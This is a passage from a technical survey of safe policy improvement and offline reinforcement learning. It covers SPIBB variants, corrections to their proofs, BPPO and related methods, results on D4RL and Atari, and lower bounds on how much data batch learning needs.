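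Nadjahi and colleagues call the method Soft-SPIBB. An exact version solves a linear program in each state. A faster, approximate version moves probability from the action with the lowest estimated value to the action with the largest gain in value per unit of budget. On the random problems with strong baselines, the approximate version beat SPIBB on average and in the worst 1% of runs.

One of the paper's two safety theorems covers policies that stay within the budget and whose average estimated advantage over the baseline is at least zero in every state. With probability at least 1−δ, such a policy's value is at most εV_max/(1−γ) below the baseline's. The proof uses the performance difference lemma. The bound holds whichever states the new policy visits, because in every state the estimated advantage is at least zero and the budget limits the effect of estimation errors.

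Soft-SPIBB doesn't check the advantage condition after its first round of policy iteration, so the full algorithm relies on the other theorem. That theorem assumes that uncertainty doesn't grow too quickly along a trajectory. After any state-action pair, the expected error of the next pair must be at most κ times the current error, for some κ below 1/γ.

### The flaw in the proof and its repair

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (Scholl, Dietrich et al., 2022) shows that this assumption fails in very simple cases. Suppose a state's only action leads to one of n final states with equal probability. If n = 2 and the batch contains 100 visits to the first state, each final state has about 50 visits. Errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the visit count, so the error is about 1.41 (√2) times as large in the final states as in the first.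 With n final states, the average error is at least √n times as large. For γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of at most 1.05, so two final states are enough to violate it.

The problem can also arise outside special constructions, because data spread out wherever an action has several outcomes. Scholl and colleagues tested the assumption on the random problems that Nadjahi and colleagues had used. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no baseline and batch for which the assumption held at every pair.

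Scholl and colleagues also corrected a detail in the other theorem. Its error bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent quantities, but a value computed from the estimated model isn't such an average. They instead used the average of the returns recorded in the batch after each pair, treating those returns as independent.

Their corrected algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, keeps the budget and adds the missing condition that, by these averages, the new policy must do at least as well as the baseline in every state. This makes the theorem apply, and it lowered average performance only slightly in 10,000 runs on each of two benchmarks. The benchmarks were the set of random problems and Wet Chicken, which rewards a boat for staying close to a waterfall without going over it.

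The corrected guarantee is still vacuous at the settings used in these experiments. On the random problems, ε = 2 and δ = 1 performed best. A δ of 1 means zero confidence, and even with a smaller δ, ε = 2 would permit a loss of 40 when the largest return is 1 and γ = 0.95.

To limit the loss to 0.1, ε would have to be 0.005. This theorem's error function has no factor of 2^|S|, which reduces the number of observations needed. Even so, on the 25-square grid with δ = 0.05, moving all the probability from one action to another would require about 2.7 million observations of each. With 1,000 observations of each, the budget allows a shift of about 2 percentage points. So a provably safe change from a batch of realistic size would be almost as small as the steps of conservative policy iteration.

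Scholl and colleagues also compared algorithms that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions, such as RaMDP, with those that use uncertainty to restrict the policy, such as the SPIBB family. Penalizing uncertain actions generally gave better average performance, while restricting the policy gave better results in the worst 1% of runs, especially with little data. On the random problems, however, DUIPI, which applies a penalty based on the estimated variance of each action's value, was the safest method once the batch had more than 100 trajectories. The best restrictive method was a version of Soft-SPIBB that counts only increases in probability against its budget. Like the lower-only variant of SPIBB, it has no guarantee.

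All of these methods restrict or penalize actions because they are rare in the batch, regardless of how much damage they might do. Well-observed actions that occasionally lead to disaster require a separate safeguard, such as the shield that Galesloot and colleagues combine with SPI.

### When states never repeat

In many problems, exact counts are useless because no state occurs twice. Laroche and colleagues' example is a simulated helicopter whose state is its two-dimensional position and velocity. It has nine actions, each a combination of thrusts. A flight ends with a reward between −1 and 10, depending on how close the helicopter lands to a target corner, or with −1 if it goes too fast.

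SPIBB's version of DQN replaces the count with a *pseudo-count*. Each recorded use of the same action adds 1 minus the distance between the state where it was used and the current state, or nothing if that distance is greater than 1. A neural network then learns the action values from the batch. Standard DQN assumes that the best-looking action will be taken in every later state. In SPIBB's version, uncertain actions in later states keep their baseline probabilities, and only the remaining probability goes to the best-looking of the other actions.

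Simão and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 batches for each algorithm. They also ran SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB without access to the baseline's probabilities, using a second neural network to estimate them from the recorded actions:

| Algorithm | Baseline's probabilities | Beat baseline, 3,000 transitions | Average return | Beat baseline, 10,000 transitions | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
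| SPIBB | known | 92.8% | 2.85 | 99.2% | 3.34 |
| Soft-SPIBB | known | 99.0% | 2.99 | 100.0% | 3.54 |
| SPIBB | estimated | 58.2% | 2.29 | 97.3% | 2.97 |
| Soft-SPIBB | estimated | 76.0% | 2.48 | 99.6% | 3.30 |
| RaMDP | not used | 0.6% | 0.37 | 87.6% | 3.16 |
| Double-DQN | not used | 0.1% | −0.77 | 7.6% | 0.25 |

The baseline averaged 2.27. Double-DQN, a refinement of DQN with no protection against uncertainty, almost always did worse than the baseline with 3,000 transitions. SPIBB used the same kind of network and the same amount of data, so the large gap between the two methods is good evidence that SPIBB's restriction matters. SPIBB's pseudo-count thresholds were only 1 for the smaller batches and 3 for the larger ones.

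The result depends on a good measure of similarity. Straight-line distance works well for the helicopter because nearby states behave alike, but it would work poorly for images or text. Simão and colleagues consider the lack of reliable uncertainty estimates the main limitation of SPIBB methods. Researchers have developed pseudo-counts for exploration, where missing a few uncertain states does little harm, but a safety method has to detect all of them.

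### An unknown baseline

The estimated baselines in the table matter because many logs come from people, such as doctors or call-centre staff, who can't state the probabilities of their choices. With a finite number of states, the natural estimate is how often each action was taken in each state. This estimate is least accurate in rarely visited states. If the batch contains two visits to a state, and in one of them the baseline took an action it takes only 2% of the time, the estimate for that action is 50%. SPIBB then copies this estimate into the new policy because the action is uncertain.

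Simão and colleagues prove that any SPI guarantee survives this substitution with a larger margin and a higher failure probability:

$$\hat\zeta = \zeta + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A|+4\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}}, \qquad \hat\delta=\delta+2\delta' .$$

R_max is the largest reward, n is the number of trajectories, and δ′ controls the chance of a bad estimate of the baseline. Later states in a trajectory depend on earlier ones, so long trajectories don't help much, and n counts trajectories instead of transitions. For the 25-square grid with δ′ = 0.05, the added margin is about 500/√n. With 10,000 trajectories the margin is about 5, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 25 million trajectories.

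No setting of the algorithm can reduce this extra term. Otherwise, as Simão and colleagues point out, someone could start with an empty batch, claim that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect a safe improvement on that policy.

In practice, estimating the baseline hurt performance much less than the bound suggests. On the random problems, SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB had slightly better averages with the estimated baseline than with the true one, although their bad runs were worse when the batch was very small. On the helicopter task, the estimated baselines were clearly worse policies than the true one. With 10,000 transitions, the neural network's estimate averaged a return of 1.88, compared with 2.27 for the true baseline, but Soft-SPIBB still reached 3.30 starting from that estimate. With 3,000 transitions, Soft-SPIBB did worse than the true baseline in about a quarter of runs, and SPIBB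 in about two fifths.

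## Small steps repeated on the same batch

SPIBB improves its policy many times on the same batch, recomputing the values and planning again until the policy stops changing. This repetition doesn't weaken its guarantee, because every round copies the baseline's probabilities for the same uncertain actions. Conservative policy iteration, TRPO and PPO instead limit each update relative to their latest policy, and they collect new data before the next update. If an algorithm limits its updates this way but gets no new data, many small steps can move its policy far from the behavior recorded in the batch.

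Laroche and colleagues object to using the online methods for SPI for two reasons. The first is that conservative policy iteration needs to sample at will. The second is that the larger steps Pirotta and colleagues introduced in 2013 only change how fast an algorithm learns. On a batch, Laroche and colleagues argue, those steps end at the optimal policy of the estimated model, which ordinary planning would also find.

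To see why, suppose safe policy iteration runs inside the estimated model. The model can simulate every new policy, so the algorithm gets exact advantages each time and every update satisfies its improvement bound. But the bound now applies to performance in the model. Online, it is useful that the method provably reaches the optimal policy after finitely many updates. In the model, the same guarantee means it ends at a policy that relies on every lucky trial in the batch, such as the policy that always opens with the menu in the telephone example.

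### A fixed distance from the data

An algorithm can also skip the simulation and work directly with the recorded states. The improvement bound of Metelli and colleagues covers this case, because its general form allows a third policy, π_b, to collect the data. Let π be the current policy and π′ the next one. Then

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac{\bar A}{1-\gamma}-\frac{\gamma\,D_b\,S}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

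Ā is the advantage of π′ over π, averaged over the states that π_b visits. S is again the gap between the highest and lowest average advantage in any state. D_b is the total difference in action probabilities between π′ and π_b, averaged over the same states as Ā, and lies between 0 and 2.

The proof starts from the performance difference lemma, which averages the advantage over the states that π′ visits. Averaging over the states that π_b visits instead introduces an error of at most S/2 times the difference between the two state distributions. That difference is at most γD_b/(1−γ). So the penalty depends on how far π′ is from π_b, the policy that collected the data, and not on how far π′ is from π.

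Metelli and colleagues note that π_b is typically the current policy. This is natural online, where the current policy has just collected the data, and D_b is then the size of the latest step. On a fixed batch, π_b never changes, so D_b is how far the policy has moved since the start.

Suppose every step changes the action probabilities by e in total, always in the same direction, with Ā = 0.25e and S = e. The bound then guarantees no loss as long as

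$$\frac{0.25\,e}{1-\gamma}\;\ge\;\frac{\gamma\,D_b\,e}{2(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad D_b\;\le\;\frac{2(1-\gamma)(0.25)}{\gamma}.$$

The step size e cancels out, so the limit on D_b does not depend on it. With γ = 0.95, the limit is about 0.026 out of a possible 2, equivalent to moving 1.3 percentage points of probability from some actions to others. An online learner can take a hundred steps of 0.01, because each is within the limit and the distance then resets to zero. A batch learner can take only two, because its distance does not reset. Cutting the step size to 0.001 lets it take 26 steps, but the total distance is still limited to about 0.026.

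Dividing the change into smaller steps can at most double the guaranteed gain. Under these assumptions, the best single step has size 0.013 and guarantees a gain of 0.033, while very many tiny steps totaling 0.026 guarantee 0.066. With rewards between 0 and 1, the maximum return is 20, so even the doubled gain is small. Online, each step of 0.013 can guarantee another 0.033 for as long as the advantages last.

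The calculation favors the batch learner by keeping the advantages at their initial size. They usually shrink as the policy improves, and the limit shrinks with them. But the limit disappears if the advantage is the same in every state, because S is then zero and it doesn't matter which states the policy visits.

It also assumes exact advantages. If each estimated advantage can be off by 0.1, the true Ā may be only 0.15e, and the limit falls to 0.016 even if S is right. With errors of 0.25 or more, the bound doesn't justify any step. The telephone example has a single state, so S is zero, the theorem sets no limit on distance, and all of the loss comes from estimation error.

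### One improvement, then stop

If distance from the data is the constraint, a simple response is to improve the policy once and stop. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, tested this on neural-network policies. (Offline reinforcement learning is another name for learning from a batch.) Their method has three parts:

1. Train a network to imitate the recorded actions, which gives an estimate of the baseline.
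2. Estimate the value of each action when the baseline makes all later decisions.
3. Find a policy with higher estimated value, while limiting or penalizing its distance from the estimated baseline.

The advantage of stopping after one round is that the algorithm evaluates only the policy that produced the data. A second round would evaluate the improved policy, whose actions the batch covers less well.

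They compared this with a multi-step version, which repeats the evaluation and improvement several times and trains each to convergence. They also ran an iterative version, which alternates single training updates of the values and the policy, as most earlier algorithms did. All three penalized the KL divergence from the baseline. The tests used D4RL, a public collection of recorded datasets, mostly from simulated robots, where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100:

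| Robot | Data from | One step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | medium policy | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker2d | medium policy | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper | medium policy | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah | medium and expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Walker2d | medium and expert | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| Hopper | medium and expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| HalfCheetah | random policy | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
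| Walker2d | random policy | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Hopper | random policy | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

Taking one step was clearly best on the medium data. The iterative algorithm often began to learn and then crashed, and it needed a stronger pull towards the baseline to stay stable. Goo and Niekum (2021) also found in *You Only Evaluate Once* that a more complicated method with a single round of evaluation was competitive on part of D4RL.

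Brandfonbrener and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. First, as the policy moves away from the baseline, fewer of the records are relevant to evaluating it. Second, each improvement step shifts the policy toward actions whose values are overestimated. The next evaluation uses the same data and starts from the previous estimates, so it keeps these errors and spreads them to other states.

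On HalfCheetah and Hopper, repeated steps did better than a single step when the data came from a random policy. A random policy tries every action often, so its data can be used to evaluate many different policies. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recommend iterative algorithms for large batches with good coverage, and one-step algorithms when the baseline is fairly good but tries few alternatives. Most SPI problems fit the second description, since organizations rarely keep a random policy in use.

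Good average scores don't guarantee safe improvement, though, and these experiments can't measure a failure probability in the SPI sense. D4RL has one dataset per task, so the ten training runs behind each average don't show how results would vary with a different dataset. Laroche and colleagues could report on their worst 1% of runs because they drew a new batch for each run.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tuned the algorithms using access to the environment, which a batch learner lacks, and tried six settings for each method. They state this openly, and it is common practice in the field. A clinic that tuned this way would have to run up to six untested policies on real callers to find out which was best.

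### PPO without new data

*Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2023) makes the strongest argument for the online methods. Offline algorithms tend to fail by choosing unfamiliar actions whose values they overestimate. PPO already discourages a policy from moving far in one update, and Zhuang and colleagues argue that this limit on each update is what offline learning needs. They conclude that some online algorithms are "naturally able to solve offline RL".

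BPPO first imitates the recorded actions and estimates the baseline's values, as the one-step method does. It then runs PPO's clipped objective, with states from the batch and actions drawn from the current policy. When an updated policy does better, it becomes the new reference for clipping.

Zhuang and colleagues support this with a lower bound on improvement. Its penalty is proportional to

$$\alpha\,(u+v+w),$$

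where α is the largest total variation between the new and current policies in any state, and u is the average total variation between them. The average total variation between the current policy and the imitated baseline is v, and w stands for the mismatch between that baseline and the records. They treat v as a constant because it doesn't depend on the new policy, and they conclude that the batch can go on improving each policy in turn.

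The value of v is fixed while the algorithm looks for the next policy, but it grows whenever the reference moves away from the baseline. Smaller steps reduce u without changing v. No choice of step size can offset the growth in v, because the possible gain is also proportional to α, so α cancels, as e did above.

The published formula also leaves out a factor of 1/(1−γ). If we restore that factor and ignore w, the bound at γ = 0.99 can guarantee an improvement only while u + v is below about 0.005. BPPO's usual starting limit lets the importance ratio range from 0.5 to 1.5, which allows a total variation of up to 0.25, so the theorem can't explain the algorithm's results.

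BPPO's average score over five training runs was higher than the imitated baseline's on each of 20 D4RL datasets covering simulated robots, robotic hands and kitchen tasks. Its total score was 1,253, compared with 831 for the baseline and 970 for the best of four competing algorithms. On the nine simulated robot datasets alone, BPPO scored 751, ahead of those four but behind three newer methods, which scored between 819 and 871.

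The successful version stays close to the data in several ways. After 500,000 steps of imitation, it takes only 1,000 gradient steps to improve the policy on these tasks. It also multiplies the clipping limit by 0.96 after each of the first 200 steps, which reduces it from 0.25 to about 0.00007. The limits therefore add up to about 25 times the first one, whereas with a constant limit the sum would keep growing.

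This decay kept the ratio between the learned policy and the baseline within its intended range. Without it, the ratio left that range and training sometimes crashed. The decay looks very much like an extra constraint, although Zhuang and colleagues describe BPPO as PPO without one. Distance from the baseline does not fully explain the crashes, because a faster decay of 0.90 could also cause one.

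BPPO also worked better when it used the baseline's advantages throughout than when it estimated new ones for each policy. According to another theorem in the paper, the error from using the baseline's advantages is small only near the baseline, so this choice also relies on the policy staying close to it. BPPO thus evaluates once, like the one-step method, but spreads the improvement over many small updates.

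Zhuang and colleagues report that moving the reference consistently beat a version that always clipped relative to the baseline. They tuned both by grid search and compared the best learning curves, which is a fair comparison of the two algorithms when well tuned but doesn't show how either would perform if nobody could try out the settings first. BPPO's initial clipping limit, one of these settings, is 0.1 for one Hopper dataset, 0.5 for a set of maze tasks and 0.25 elsewhere.

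Deciding whether to move the reference is also difficult. The algorithm moves it only if J(π) is greater than J(π_k), where π_k is the current reference, but its listing doesn't specify how to measure J. Running both policies in the environment would collect new data, which the batch setting rules out. Estimating J from the batch would bring back the problems of evaluating one policy from another policy's data, and noise alone could lead the algorithm to accept a worse policy.

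### A moving reference and a fixed anchor

A year later, Ma, Hao and colleagues, in *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, presented an offline form of conservative policy iteration at NeurIPS 2024. Their concern was that many offline algorithms hold the policy close to the one that collected the data, even when that policy is poor. They therefore replace the reference after every update. The new policy maximizes estimated value minus τ times its KL divergence from the current policy, which gives

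$$\pi_{t+1}(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi_t(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}.$$

Q is the estimated value of taking action a in state s and then following π_t. A larger τ means smaller steps.

For finite states and actions, this process provably converges to the best policy that uses only actions the baseline might take. After t updates, the current policy's value in any state is at most √(2 ln|A|/t)/(1−γ)² below that of this best policy. Each updated policy is at least as good as the last. Updates on a batch require only computer time, so t can be as large as the user likes.

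The theorem assumes that Q is exact and includes neither an observation count nor a δ. An action that the baseline takes 2% of the time is just as eligible as one it takes 98% of the time. If Q comes from the estimated model, the process instead converges to the best policy in that model among the recorded actions, which is what Laroche and colleagues warned about.

The formula also shows that small steps give little protection. If Q stays the same, k updates multiply the original probabilities by e^{kQ/τ}, just as a single update with τ/k would. With τ = 0.5, the two lucky menu calls in the telephone example would raise the menu's share from 2% to 5% after one update, 53% after four and 98% after eight.

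Ma and colleagues tested this on a 7-by-7 grid, using 10,000 moves collected from a policy that mostly headed away from the goal. With a moving reference, their method found the best route at all three values of τ they tried, whereas with a fixed reference it did worse when τ was large. The method had a good deal of data to learn from, since with four actions per square the batch averages about 51 moves per state-action pair.

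However, the plain method performed poorly on larger tasks with neural networks. The exact update can never pick an action that the baseline rules out, but a network trained for a limited number of steps can. Ma and colleagues therefore split the penalty into two parts, one with weight λ that pulls the new policy towards the current one, and one with weight 1−λ that pulls it towards the policy that collected the data. They mostly set λ to 0.5 or 0.7, and the final policy could be poor at 0.9.

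This fixed anchor limits the total movement. Solving the update with both penalties gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi_t(a|s)^{\lambda}\,\pi_b(a|s)^{1-\lambda}\,e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}.$$

If Q stays the same, the influence of each earlier update is now multiplied by λ every round. The sum 1 + λ + λ² + … is 1/(1−λ), so the policy can never move further than a single update 1/(1−λ) times as large would take it. This factor is 2 for λ = 0.5 and about 3.3 for λ = 0.7, so the menu's share in the telephone example would level off at 13% or 36%, respectively, instead of approaching 100%. In real training Q changes too, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it suggests why a λ close to 1 is risky.

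The method differs only slightly from TD3+BC, a standard offline algorithm that maximizes estimated value while penalizing distance from the recorded actions. With the anchor, it averaged 79.5 on 15 robot datasets, compared with 67.5 for TD3+BC and 82.9 for EDAC, the best method in the comparison. A version with two policies, which uses the one with the higher estimated value as the reference, averaged 80.5. On one of the hardest mazes, the single-policy method scored 20.6, about half the score of several competitors.

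The choice of settings matters here too. Ma and colleagues list a separate τ and λ for each dataset, with τ ranging from 0.05 to 2 on the robots. However, they also report that the method still beat TD3+BC and two other standard algorithms overall with very little tuning. For the mazes, they discarded the runs in which the value estimates diverged, which a batch learner can check, and chose five of the others at random instead of running the trained policies to pick the best.

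### Splitting one budget into several steps

In these comparisons, the value estimates, the reference and the total distance can all change together. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, separated two of these by fixing a total budget T and dividing it into K steps of size T/K. A larger T means a weaker pull towards the data. Their method is TD3+BC when K = 1. When K is larger, it trains a chain of policies, each kept close to the previous one, and deploys only the last.

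They used nine robot datasets, four training runs per setting and 18 values of T. The average scores were:

| Total budget T | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 68.7 | 69.1 |
| above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 63.8 | 71.2 | 79.9 |
| above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 24.9 | 33.2 | 41.4 |

Splitting the budget made little difference when T was small and a large difference in the middle range. For T above 1.5, four steps gave an average score below 20 in 25% of the combinations of dataset and budget, compared with 54% for one step. All scores came from the policy at the end of training, without choosing the best stopping point.

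This doesn't necessarily contradict the argument that dividing a fixed distance gains little, because T is a coefficient in the training objective and not a measured distance. Choi and colleagues ran a control with four policies in which the later ones stayed near the first policy instead of their predecessors. Compared with this control, moving the reference to each policy's predecessor helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and it lowered the score by 0.73 points on average. The moving reference therefore can't account for most of the gain.

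A more likely source is the first policy in the chain. Its step is only T/K, so with T = 4 and four steps it has a budget of 1, within the range where a single step works well. The algorithm also uses this policy's actions to learn the values. In a separate test, those actions were closer to the recorded ones than TD3+BC's were, while the final policy had moved further away. Choi and colleagues did not show that this made the values more accurate, but that would fit Brandfonbrener and colleagues' finding that evaluation becomes inaccurate away from the data. The later policies also contributed in the middle range, where the last policy scored about 9 points more than the first, though for T between 12 and 20 the difference was about zero.

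Value estimates that don't depend on the policy in training remove this benefit of a cautious first step, and the results with them were less consistent. More steps helped on one Hopper dataset at a budget of about 2.5. On expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah, at a budget of 1.5, a single step kept its high score, but the scores collapsed with more steps.

The paper's theory correctly shows that, when the penalty is squared distance, moving the reference lets several steps reach points that no single step can. Suppose a learner starts at (1, 1) and takes steps to minimize ½(x² + 2y²). Two steps of size 1 take it to (1/4, 1/9). A single step of size 3 also reaches x = 1/4, but with y = 1/7, and no single step reaches (1/4, 1/9). But under the KL penalty with fixed values, several steps always have the same result as one larger step. Reaching more policies is useful only if the value estimates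 are accurate enough to identify the better ones.

Choi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on improvement, which has the form

$$F(\pi_K)-F(\pi_0)\;\ge\;\text{(a movement term)}\;-\;\sum_k \xi_k\;-\;2\varepsilon .$$

Here ξ_k is the optimization error in step k and ε is the largest error in the estimate of F. The estimation error enters the bound only twice, however many steps there are, because the intermediate estimates cancel. This does not show that true performance avoids the accumulation problem, because F averages action values over the recorded states, while true performance depends on the states the new policy visits. The bound also assumes a known ε for every policy in the chain and fixed action values, but the values kept changing in the TD3+BC experiments.

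Someone with only a batch has to choose T, but Choi and colleagues identified the good ranges after seeing the scores. When they chose T on two of the robots and applied it to the third, the results were mixed.

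## Learning from another policy's data: experiments and lower bounds

Online learners usually have two advantages over batch learners: they get more data, and the data come from their own actions. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) measures the second advantage separately by giving two learners the same data but letting only one choose the actions. The idea comes from a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input but only one controlled the pair's movements. Only that animal learned to see properly.

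### Two networks, one stream of data

Both learners were Double-DQN networks, the method that performed very badly on the helicopter batches. They had the same architecture but different random starting weights. The active network played an Atari game for 200 million steps, and both networks trained on the same samples from the active network's most recent million steps, in the same order. The passive network played only in tests, and neither network trained on data from those tests.

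Ostrovski and colleagues found that the passive network generally failed across 57 Atari games, and again with other network designs and on smaller control tasks. The data were clearly good enough to learn from, because the active network learned from them. After 100 million steps, the two networks rated different actions highest in more than 75% of states on average. Their value estimates tended to agree for actions that the active network usually took, and agreed less for the others. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and the errors grew during training.

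The likely reason is that each network starts with its own errors. When the active network overvalues an action, it takes that action, gets a lower return than it predicted and trains on the result. The passive network overvalues different actions, which the active network may seldom take. For example, if the active network acts at random 1% of the time and the game has 18 actions, each action other than its highest-valued one comes up about once in 1,800 visits to a state. When the passive network is tested, it takes its own highest-valued action on nearly every visit. The shared data therefore correct the active network's overestimates but leave many of the passive network's uncorrected.

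In one variant, both networks played, and the passive network trained on a mixture of its own data and the other's. When its own data made up 10–20% of the mixture, the gap shrank substantially, and at half it disappeared. A small share probably helps this much because a network's own play concentrates on the actions it overvalues.

### Which part of the method fails

DQN computes the target for each value from its own estimate of the next state's value. This is called *bootstrapping* (unrelated to the statistical bootstrap), and it can spread an error from one state to others. Ostrovski and colleagues therefore tried giving the passive network the active network's targets instead. This removed the overestimation but narrowed the performance gap only slightly, and the passive network still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping therefore makes the problem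 worse but is not its main cause. Even if a network's values are not too high overall, it can choose badly by ranking two actions in the wrong order.

Action coverage mattered more. When the active network acted at random more often, the passive network came closer to its performance. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes repeated the previous action, made no real difference. This fits the explanation, since repeating an action doesn't add untried actions to the data. Letting the passive network sample from a longer history helped somewhat, but mostly delayed the failure.

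The network must also estimate the values of rare actions from those of common ones, and these estimates can be wrong. On the smaller control tasks, the gap shrank with network width and grew with depth. On Atari, the gap closed when the passive network shared all but the last layer with the active network, so that it learned only the final linear layer from the active network's data. Extra updates made the passive network worse, so insufficient training wasn't the problem.

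The most relevant experiment for safe policy improvement starts with a good policy. Ostrovski and colleagues trained a network normally for part of the run, then froze it and made a copy. The frozen network, which can be treated as the baseline, kept playing, and the copy trained on the resulting data. Although the copy started out identical to the baseline and had an unlimited supply of data, its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games.

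The collapse was just as bad when the copy only learned to predict the returns that followed each recorded action, which involves no bootstrapping. Its predictions became accurate on the recorded data, but its predictions for rare actions were wrong, and it then took some of those actions. This procedure is close to the one-step method of Brandfonbrener and colleagues without the limit on distance from the baseline. So evaluating once is not enough to protect a policy, and much of the one-step method's protection must come from the distance limit.

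Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data unless something strongly restrains the network. Their networks had no such restraint, unlike the batch methods in the previous sections. The experiments therefore show how much worse an ordinary online algorithm does when it stops generating its own data, but not how well a batch algorithm could do with the same data.

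### A reward that no fixed batch is likely to contain

A lower bound applies to every possible algorithm. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Zanette (2020) constructs a family of problems that an online learner can solve in a few trials but a batch learner can solve only with an enormous dataset.

In the first state of each problem, the agent can either take an action that gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode, or choose a d-dimensional vector *a* with no negative coordinates and a length of at most 1. Each problem also has a hidden unit vector *w*. Choosing *a* leads to a second state with probability a·w/γ, capped at 1, and otherwise ends the episode. In the second state, the agent again chooses a vector from the same set.

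The problem has two versions, which are identical except in a small region around *w*. In the first, an action that points almost exactly along *w* also earns a reward of a·w − γ whenever this is positive. Always choosing *w* then earns 1−γ per turn, for a total return of 1. In the second, these actions earn nothing, so the best choice is the special action, with its return of 0.5.

A batch chosen in advance has to include an action in every region where *w* might lie. Zanette proves that this takes at least

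$$\gamma\sqrt{d}\left(\frac{1}{2^{2.5}(1-\gamma)}\right)^{(d-1)/2}$$

different actions, when d is at least 5. For d = 20 and γ = 0.99, that is more than 3 trillion. With fewer, there is always some *w* for which both versions produce the same data. The learner can then take the safe 0.5 and possibly miss a return of 1, or bet on the hidden reward and possibly get 0.

An online learner needs only d + 1 trials, or 21 here. It first tries one action along each of the 20 axes, and each time the probability of reaching the second state reveals one coordinate of *w*. It then tries *w* and sees whether there is a reward. A batch learner could also work out *w* from a batch containing the first 20 trials, but it couldn't try *w* to check for the reward.

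Most of the assumptions favour the batch learner. It sees the exact probabilities and mean reward of every recorded action, as if each had been repeated infinitely often. It also knows that the optimal action values are a linear function of d + 1 known features. More repetitions of the same actions therefore can't help. (The online learner gets exact probabilities too. In practice it would have to repeat each trial many times to estimate them.)

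The result depends on having infinitely many actions and no fixed end to an episode. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, one exact observation of each state-action pair reveals the whole problem. With a fixed horizon of H turns and linear values, dH well-chosen observations are enough. In Zanette's problem, the learner can identify which version it faces from a single record in the right region. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out learning a better policy from a batch that already contains the actions that policy needs.

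### A combination lock

*The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves that learning a good policy can require exponentially many samples in ordinary problems with finitely many states and actions. The result applies when all the data comes from a policy chosen before anyone knows how the environment works.

The hard case is a combination lock. At each position, one of A actions leads to the next position and the others lead to a dead end. Only the last correct action produces a reward, which is positive on average in one version of the problem and negative in the other. The correct action at each position is the one the data-collecting policy takes least often, so its probability is at most 1/A. With four actions and ten positions, the policy completes the sequence at most once in about 1,050,000 episodes on average, and all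 other episodes look the same in both versions.

For S states and a horizon of H turns, the number of episodes needed to get within ε of the best policy is at least on the order of

$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The number of states limits the exponent because there are only A^S ways to assign one action to each state, however long the horizon is. Xiao and colleagues also show that ordinary planning in the estimated model comes close to this rate when a uniformly random policy collects the data. So in the worst case, a more sophisticated batch algorithm can't do much better than ordinary planning.

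An online learner can solve the lock one position at a time. Once it finds the first correct action, it can repeat that action in every later episode and work on the second. With four actions and ten positions, it finds the sequence in at most 40 episodes, plus some repetitions to find out whether the reward is positive. A batch learner could also solve the lock if it had samples of every state-action pair. The number of samples it needs would then grow only in proportion to SA/(ε²(1−γ)³), apart from logarithmic factors. But collecting such samples usually requires a simulator, because a real policy has to reach a state before it can try actions there.

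Logs from a working system can be less useful for learning a better policy than data collected by choosing actions at random. Xiao and colleagues prove that the lower bound on the amount of data needed rises when the data-collecting policy favours some actions over others. For example, if a better telephone script needs three particular actions in a row, and the current script uses each of them 2% of the time, the whole sequence appears about once in 125,000 calls.

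Learning a policy within ε of the best possible performance can take exponentially many episodes even if the data-collecting policy is already within 2ε. In the lock, a policy that never reaches the end can be nearly optimal because discounting makes the reward there small. We can't tell from its good performance whether the log contains the actions needed for the remaining improvement.

Like Zanette's theorem, this one describes the worst case. If the baseline takes each of the ten correct actions 90% of the time, about 35% of episodes contain the whole sequence, and a modest batch is enough to learn that the sequence works. Xiao and colleagues object that successful benchmark results almost always use data from a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, which they call unrealistic. That objection seems too strong for safe policy improvement, where the batch often comes from a competent system.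 It still applies if the improvement depends on something the system rarely does.

### The cost is forgone improvement

Both theorems are about finding a good policy. Neither implies that a batch learner must do worse than its baseline, since it can always keep the baseline, which requires no data. If the baseline in Zanette's problem takes the special action, keeping it guarantees the 0.5 but gives up a possible further 0.5. In the lock, SPIBB would keep the baseline's probabilities for the rare actions, so the operator would miss the reward in one version and avoid a penalty in the other.

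Having only a batch therefore limits how much an algorithm can improve, rather than making it worse, provided that it keeps the baseline wherever evidence is missing. The copied Atari networks lost performance because nothing made them keep the baseline in those cases.

### Fixed preference pairs and fresh replies

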